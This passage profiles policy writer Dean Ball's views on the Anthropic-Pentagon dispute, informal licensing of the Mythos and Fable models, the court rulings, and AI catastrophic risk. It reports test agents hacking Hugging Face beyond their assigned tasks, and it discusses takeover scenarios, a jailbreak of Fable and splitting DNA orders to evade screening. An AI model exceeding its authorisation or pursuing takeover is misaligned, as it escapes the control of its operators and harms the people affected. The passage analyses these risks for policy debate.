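Critics of Anthropic think the threat to democracy comes from the company, not, as Ball argued, from the government. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* attacks Amodei's suggestion that Anthropic's experts can protect the public interest while Congress lags behind the technology. It objects that sovereignty traditionally belongs to states and that nobody elected Anthropic. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that the United States cannot tolerate an "independent power structure" built on AI that seeks to be free of US control.

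Ball replied that every company and private citizen is independent of the government in this sense. JPMorgan is also an independent power structure, and he thinks it should be. He argued that if AI is so powerful that private firms should not be allowed to control it, the government should nationalise the AI companies, and he complained that people who make Thompson's argument won't acknowledge that conclusion.

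That reply answers the strongest version of the objection well, but there are positions in between. Congress could, for example, require AI suppliers to serve the military on any lawful terms without taking them over. Ball's own procurement clause is another, since it would have let the government set the terms only for its classified work. A critic who wants only that much doesn't really disagree with him. Ball told Klein that the department and political leaders, not Amodei, should judge when autonomous weapons are ready for use.

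The deeper disagreement is over whether the government should have sole control of the most powerful AI. Ball thinks the state is the worst candidate because it already has a monopoly on legitimate violence. American law contains a vast number of broad statutes that people can live under only because officials don't fully enforce them. With enough AI, the government could enforce them all against everyone. Ball would rather have many models, built by different companies on different moral philosophies, with markets and common-law liability restraining the companies. In *Clawed* he urged readers not to assume that "democratic" control of AI means government control.

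Ball doesn't object in principle to a state building its own AI models. He expects that police departments will one day use autonomous weapons that can kill Americans, and he accepts this if the right controls exist, including a human who is legally responsible for what each AI agent does. He doesn't think those controls exist yet.

Klein raised a harder problem, that a model might really have values and the government relying on it might start acting against them. A Republican administration might fear Claude, and a later Democratic one might call Elon Musk's xAI a supply-chain risk for the same reason. Ball agreed that the problem was real and that nobody knew how big it was. His answer was pluralism and the First Amendment, which would protect the companies but wouldn't help a general decide which model is safe to rely on.

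Ball's main criticism of Anthropic at this stage was that it had rushed into national security work. No other company wanted the classified business in 2024, and Claude could not yet do much that was interesting. He also doubted that a contract would stop the government from using a model however it liked. He said that in Amodei's place he might have refused to sell until Congress passed legal protections, although he admitted that this would have left the military weaker. Refusing to sell fits his principles better than what Anthropic did, because it doesn't involve a company trying to write military policy.

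The Pentagon instead signed with OpenAI, which said it had the same red lines. Ball, who has worked at OpenAI since July, was undecided about the deal in March. He doubted that its contractual protections meant much but found OpenAI's plan to enforce limits through its own cloud systems and model safeguards more promising. He thought personal grudges against Anthropic might explain the Pentagon's choice.

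### Mythos and informal licensing

In early April Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company let only selected organisations use it. When Anthropic wanted to give more companies access, the White House said no. Anthropic complied, though it was unclear whether officials had any legal power to stop it, according to TheZvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

Ball called this "a licensing regime — informal, highly improvised, but a licensing regime nonetheless" (quoted in MindStudio's *Dean Ball on Claude Mythos*). Until then, developers had trained and tested their models and released them freely. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) also describes the new arrangement as ad hoc licensing and contrasts it with the AI Action Plan's approach.

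An informal licence has some of the drawbacks of a formal one but few of its protections, such as published criteria and the right to appeal a refusal. Neil Chilson, whom TheZvi cites, argued that informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected insiders. In this case the refusal itself probably did little harm.

On a Lawfare podcast, Ball and the law scholar Kevin Frazier discussed the alternatives and the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority to make developers submit models for vetting before release. They had proposed a voluntary scheme in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would "kick the tires" of new models. The administration then chose a similar approach, an executive order that offered 30 days of classified cyber testing. Officials insisted that the testing was voluntary, which became important when Anthropic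 released its next model.

### The Fable restrictions

Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos with strict safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. Anthropic released it on a Wednesday in June 2026 and had orders to withdraw it by Friday, as Goertzel (2026) recounted in *The Anthropic Fable Farce*.

In *Leviathan Waking* (16 June 2026), Ball tried to reconstruct what had happened. Officials learned of a jailbreak that got around some of Fable's safeguards, and they demanded that Anthropic take the model down. Anthropic did not, so the government imposed export controls that barred all foreigners from using Fable or Mythos. Because Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, it had to withdraw both models worldwide. By some accounts it also stopped using them internally, since some of its employees were foreign. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*,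 a forum post that accuses the government of singling Anthropic out, notes that nobody had applied export controls to an AI model before.

Ball repeatedly wrote "it is not clear" in his summary. He didn't know which officials had acted, how serious the jailbreak was, how specifically they had described it to Anthropic, or why the company had refused. He complained that there was "no text for me to draw on, and no actual policy to criticize". His main objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't find the mistakes in an unpublished rule and companies can't work out how to comply with it. In this case, nobody could tell whether the government wanted Anthropic to fix one jailbreak, prevent all jailbreaks or apologise. Fixing one is feasible, but as Ball has said elsewhere, every model has some jailbreaks, so a rule against all of them would amount to a ban.

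He made the point with an analogy about a country with a big pharmaceutical industry and no drug regulator. A company warns that its new cancer drug is dangerous at slightly too high a dose, and the government responds by offering voluntary safety reviews. The company skips the review and sells the drug. A few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from "implausibly laissez-faire" to "incomprehensibly strict".

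Ball was gentler here than he had been about the designation. In March he had written that public institutions behaved "erratically, maliciously, and without strategic clarity". In the June analogy the government is "understandably upset" and new to the job, although he suspected that it also enjoyed dominating a disobedient company. He was probably gentler because a jailbreak in a powerful model is a real safety problem that a government might reasonably want to control, whereas the designation punished a company for the terms of sale it offered.

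He was also harder on Anthropic. He portrayed its staff as "hopelessly literal nerds" and "more than a little bit obstinate" for taking the word "voluntary" at face value. He wrote that Anthropic was formally free to release Fable without approval, but should have had the common sense to be careful, because it was still fighting the Pentagon over the designation and it supported Democratic candidates. Many people in Washington had already seen the rapid release of Mythos as a move against the government.

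This criticism is in tension with his other views. It implies that a company should treat a voluntary review as compulsory because officials dislike the company, which means cooperating with the kind of informal licensing he had condemned in the spring. Ball was giving advice about survival and wasn't defending the officials, but following that advice would make the informal system work more smoothly and give Congress less reason to replace it.

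In late June the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos again but still withheld Fable, according to *The Once and Future Fable 5*. Another post from the time, *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*, criticized the White House for deciding case by case who could use frontier models. Anthropic has since made Fable available to the public again.

### The court cases

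The two lawsuits have produced opposite rulings. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation. She found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising its position in the press and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic again on 28 August, and Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Lin's finding supports Ball's view that the government had attacked speech, but it rests on the narrower ground of what Anthropic had told the press and doesn't depend on his theory that a model's character is a form of expression.

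The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court declined in April to suspend that designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. On 25 September the court ruled against the company, two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk of the kind the Act covers.

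That ruling weakens Ball's claim in *Clawed* that the government reserves this power for companies controlled by foreign adversaries. He was right about how officials had used it in the past, but the majority allowed them to use it against an American supplier over its contract terms. Anthropic protested that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

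In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) welcomed the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Ball had never disputed that, but he objected that the department had used a measure meant for enemies when it could have cancelled a contract. His worry about other companies also looks more plausible since the ruling. The trade group CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a supply-chain risk.

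On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. As of early December there is no report of a decision. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, so Anthropic's victory in San Francisco isn't enough to get Claude back into the Pentagon.

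## Catastrophic and biological risk, and the move to OpenAI

Ball has opposed most AI regulation while expecting AI to become far more capable than people. He explained how he holds both views in a long podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems. Wiblin recorded it on 24 September 2025, six weeks after Ball left the White House.

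Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at over 80%, maybe 90%. He meant a system robustly better than humans at every kind of thinking, and he expected it in five to ten years or slightly longer. He also said existing methods would be enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem.

### Why he doubts a takeover

He thought the odds of a model turning on humanity were low, though not zero. One reason was that war is expensive and destroys wealth. In his view, "the most successful conquerors of the modern era are business enterprises, not countries", so an AI that wanted power would do better by making itself enormously useful.

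That is a reason to expect less violence, but it doesn't show that people would stay in control. Ball partly conceded this, saying that if he is right, a world with well-behaved AI would be very hard to distinguish from one where AI behaved well only because it was profitable. People in the second world would keep handing over responsibility to AI because of good behaviour that might not last. Trade is also better than force only while the other side has something to offer.

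His other reason was that the physical world changes slowly. The US Navy has nuclear submarines that it doesn't plan to retire until the 2050s, and Ball thought linking up the military's hardware would take another 15 or 20 years. When Wiblin raised the possibility of a coup by an AI that already ran most of the military, Ball replied that the government's actual problem was getting the military to use AI at all. By June 2026 he thought military adoption had gone better than he expected, which makes this barrier look a little weaker.

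Ball made his fullest case in March 2026, in the Hyperdimensional essay *2023*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and he argues that much of the world can't be worked out that way. If a dry planet were about to get rain, he writes, no amount of intelligence could predict exactly where its rivers and lakes would be in 50 years, because no calculation reaches the answer faster than nature does. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Anyone who wants to change a cell or an economy faces this limit and has to do experiments, which take time and money. Other knowledge is secret or spread across many people. For example, no single employee of the chipmaker TSMC knows everything its staff collectively know. Ball concludes that a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, would fail to take over the world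 even without any safeguards.

*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that an AI would only have to be better than people, not omnipotent. It compares today's AI to a tiger cub and asks readers to picture a future in which AI runs armies and biology laboratories and does nearly all jobs. One commenter adds that Ball's argument would also prove that humans cannot cause human extinction.

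The reply seems right about the long run. Ball's obstacles would slow down an AI that tried to seize power overnight from outside the world's institutions, but they would do much less against one that people had spent twenty years putting in charge of those institutions. So the obstacles would mostly delay the risk. Another commenter on the post made the similar point that if superintelligence can't arrive suddenly, people can work on controlling it along the way. Ball himself thinks alignment is something people will "muddle through" and never finally solve.

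This disagreement matters for policy. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence might quickly invent molecular machines and use them to take over. Ball wrote that if he believed this could happen almost instantly, he would support a ban on AI development too. Wiblin, who put the risk of a rogue AI at around 10%, thought there were options with much smaller downsides, such as interpretability research, transparency rules and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that these would help in a wide range of possible futures.

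### Biological misuse and layered defences

Ball has no such doubts about people using AI to cause a catastrophe. "Of course that's a real threat model, obviously," he told 80,000 Hours. He mocked the idea that the law already deals with a man-made pandemic because the terrorist would be liable, joking that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He thought AI developers had a responsibility to reduce the risk beforehand.

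Ball thought that suing the developer would be more useful, but he doubted that it would be enough. A court might well hold a company liable for a pandemic that its model helped to cause. The ruling would depend on how careful the company had been, whether the attacker had jailbroken the model, and how much the model's help added to what was available elsewhere. But the damage could run to trillions of dollars, and a company that would go bankrupt long before paying that much has little reason to spend more on preventing the worst outcome. Ball compared this to oil spills that cost more than a tanker company could pay, and he called the problem the canonical argument for regulation.

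Eight days later he published a federal bill that relied on disclosure and common-law liability and set no minimum precautions. He had told Wiblin that liability suits a transitional period in which nobody knows what rules to write. He may be right, but relying on liability leaves the gap he had just described.

He wants to fill it with several imperfect defences in a row. AI companies would monitor how people use their models, send suspicious cases to human reviewers and be able to reach law enforcement very quickly. Companies that make DNA to order would check both the customer and each sequence for signs of a pathogen or toxin. Ball compared this screening to that of Stripe, a payments company that weighs many signals about a purchase and adds a verification step when it is unsure. A legitimate virologist could still get an order through. If an attacker got past these checks, routine genetic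 sequencing might catch the outbreak early, germ-killing ultraviolet light and better ventilation would slow its spread indoors, and manufacturers would quickly produce a tailored vaccine.

Ball knows that every layer of defence can fail. If suppliers screen all orders above 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), an attacker can order pieces of 49 and join them. He said people in government talked about "a series of 95% solutions". If two defences each stop 95% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 400 gets through both, and a third such defence cuts that to one in 8,000. But they may not fail independently, because a model that helps someone design a pathogen could also help them split up the order.

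The AI Action Plan contains part of this scheme. It proposes requiring institutions with federal research funding to use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforcing that requirement instead of relying on voluntary promises. It also proposes that suppliers share data about suspicious customers. Ball worked on updating the Biden administration's screening framework while he was at OSTP. The funding rule doesn't apply to buyers without federal funding, a group that probably includes any terrorist, but a supplier that sets up screening for universities may well use it for everyone.

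### Why he would rather wait

Ball thinks governments should act early on biosecurity, because the threat and the remedies are fairly clear. He says they should not act early on rules for AI systems as a whole. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency," meaning that early choices are hard to undo.

His main example was open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He worried about companies becoming too powerful, and said that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". Open-weight models might prevent this by spreading the technology, so a law that crippled them could bring about the outcome it was meant to avoid. But he also said that maybe open source is "actually terrible", and he didn't think anyone knew enough yet to choose.

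He was also unsure how models would learn new skills on the job. If they do it by keeping a very long record of what they have seen, the way they are governed wouldn't have to change much. If they constantly update their own parameters, a model could become quite different after passing its safety tests, and it would need different rules. He expected teachers' unions, actors and therapists to try to use any central AI regulator to protect their jobs, which would distract it from safety.

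Wiblin objected that governments that wait for clarity may run out of time to build the rules and institutions they need. He argued that early rules would let governments learn from mistakes, and that AI would never stop changing long enough for a perfect moment to act. He compared Ball to a doctor who recommends one thing to the patient and would do another himself. Ball answered that he would bet his own money on his forecasts, but that being 60% or 70% confident was not enough to impose a policy on millions of people.

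Wiblin also suggested a compromise on open-weight models. A developer could train a large model to refuse advanced virology questions, then train a smaller one on its answers. The smaller model would never learn the dangerous material, so the developer could release it. Ball liked looking for solutions of this kind but wasn't sure they worked at scale.

In the interview, Ball gave too little weight to a drawback of his caution, which is that waiting also has effects that are hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and companies that grow rich in the meantime can lobby against later rules. He hasn't always waited for certainty either. He told Wiblin that he came round to SB 53 partly because of o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about a month after the last amendments to SB 1047. It convinced him that much stronger abilities were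 close, and he changed his policy advice based on that forecast.

### AI that improves AI

In the September interview, Ball expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, to run into shortages of computing power and big ideas. By February 2026 he sounded more urgent. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he predicted that within a year or two each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems, and that almost all of this would happen out of public view.

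A week later, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he gave a range of outcomes. In the slow case, noticeably better models would arrive every month or two instead of every three or four months. In the fast case, superintelligence would follow within a few months to two years of automated research starting in earnest. He thought something in between was most likely. A reader from the AI Futures Project, which expects an intelligence explosion, commented that AI was so far speeding up research by less than 50%, and that the explosion would come only around the time AI could do all the work.

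Ball pointed out that there were no security standards for frontier labs and no testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems, but he opposed creating any yet because he thought officials would probably make safety worse. Instead, he wanted independent verification organisations, under federal oversight, to check whether labs keep their own published promises. Auditors do something similar for company accounts, and he estimated that their fees average less than 0.1% of revenue.

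Ball had a recent example of what happens without such bodies. Within 24 hours of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. People argued about it online because no trusted institution could settle the question.

Ball thought verification might not need a new law, because an insurer could demand it before covering a lab. He disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. He acknowledged that verifiers could become too close to the industry, cost too much for new companies or end up doing only superficial checks. A bigger problem was that he expected the verifiers' time to come "over the coming year or two", and in his fast case superintelligence might arrive sooner.

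In June 2026 he was also open to antitrust clearance for a narrow, coordinated slowdown. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so labs that wanted to slow down together might be afraid even to discuss it. Clearance would remove that legal risk without ordering any lab to stop. Supporting the idea would still be a notable step for Ball, who had told Wiblin that a global pause was "effectively impossible".

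### The move to OpenAI

On 18 June 2026 Ball announced in *That Untravell'd World* (2026) that he was joining OpenAI. He started on 6 July as head of Strategic Futures, a small new team that reports to Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. The team covers catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, the effect of AI on jobs, and relations between AI labs, governments and society. Ball wrote that it would work on proposals for legislation and on how OpenAI governs itself. He remained a non-resident senior fellow at FAI.

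Axios saw the hire as a gain for a company that was already better than its competitors at dealing with Washington. Ball's influence inside OpenAI is harder to judge. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* says the team operates "like an internal think tank" and focuses on research and writing, which would leave executives free to ignore its advice.

Within weeks he was in a public dispute over Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. His remarks about it in July drew a backlash, including the insult from Emil Michael. Critics also said that his employer now biased his analysis. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in what Americans think of a free Chinese rival.

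Ball's posts for OpenAI carry a note saying that they give his own views and not necessarily the company's. He was also already wondering publicly in September 2025 whether open source might be terrible, which is some evidence that the worry didn't come from his job at OpenAI. But an employer can influence which worries a writer airs, and the note doesn't help readers detect that.

### Power without people

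Ball launched the team's blog on 20 August with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which argues that concentration of power is the most serious long-run risk from AI. Governments have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and police to enforce their decisions, civil servants to carry them out, and workers to pay taxes. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software could replace much of the bureaucracy, and the state could tax data centres instead of wages. Rulers might then have little reason to bargain with the public, even if elections continued.

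The argument depends on machines replacing soldiers and police, which Ball wrote "may soon" be possible, but it doesn't require a coup or a disobedient model. A year earlier he had dismissed a machine takeover on the grounds that military technology moves slowly. The two views are consistent if the newer argument is about the distant future, but that future should also make him worry more about machines escaping human control.

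Ball wants competing centres of power to check one another, as the American founders did. He doesn't want power spread as widely as possible, because a world where any malicious individual can easily harm millions is also badly balanced. He would allow collective action only against a small class of serious risks. If an AI agent's action could hurt bystanders or their property, he wants it to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but he thinks people should be free to use AI anonymously in many other settings.

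By then he also had an example of an AI danger that involved no malicious human. In July, hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for developing AI, and exposed its internal infrastructure, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball wrote in August that the agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had neither expected nor authorised. He added that people were right to worry about superintelligent AI "untethered" from human control.

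In September 2025, Ball said that someone would probably have to build a rogue AI on purpose. The Hugging Face break-in was much less serious than a takeover, but nobody intended it. In his post, Ball doesn't mention that the agents belonged to OpenAI, an awkward omission for someone whose independence is in question.

### "The Silent Consensus"

Ball gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October and published a version of it, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on 18 November. He opened with the security flaws that frontier models were then finding in the internet's core infrastructure, and predicted that governments would write much of their AI policy during such emergencies.

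Ball mainly criticized a belief he thinks most of the AI industry holds without saying so, that machines will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments. He said people in the industry don't necessarily think this would be good, but they share the intuition that nobody can stop it. "I despise the silent consensus," he told the audience, The Harvard Crimson reported. He agrees that AI will become smarter than people, but he doesn't accept that people must therefore give up control.

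As evidence, Ball argued that a believer in the consensus five or ten years ago, if told about today's AI, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is suggestive at best, because he was guessing at an imaginary person's forecast and companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology. In March he had written that he did not know what AI would do to the labour market over the next decade. Some jobs may also have survived because of rules he dislikes, such as the workplace-safety rules that, he told Wiblin, require a human inspector where a drone could do the work.

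Ball conceded that he could be wrong. He told the Harvard audience that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, people may have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles. In 2025 he had told Wiblin that an AI seeking power would probably go into business, which he gave as a reason not to expect a violent takeover.
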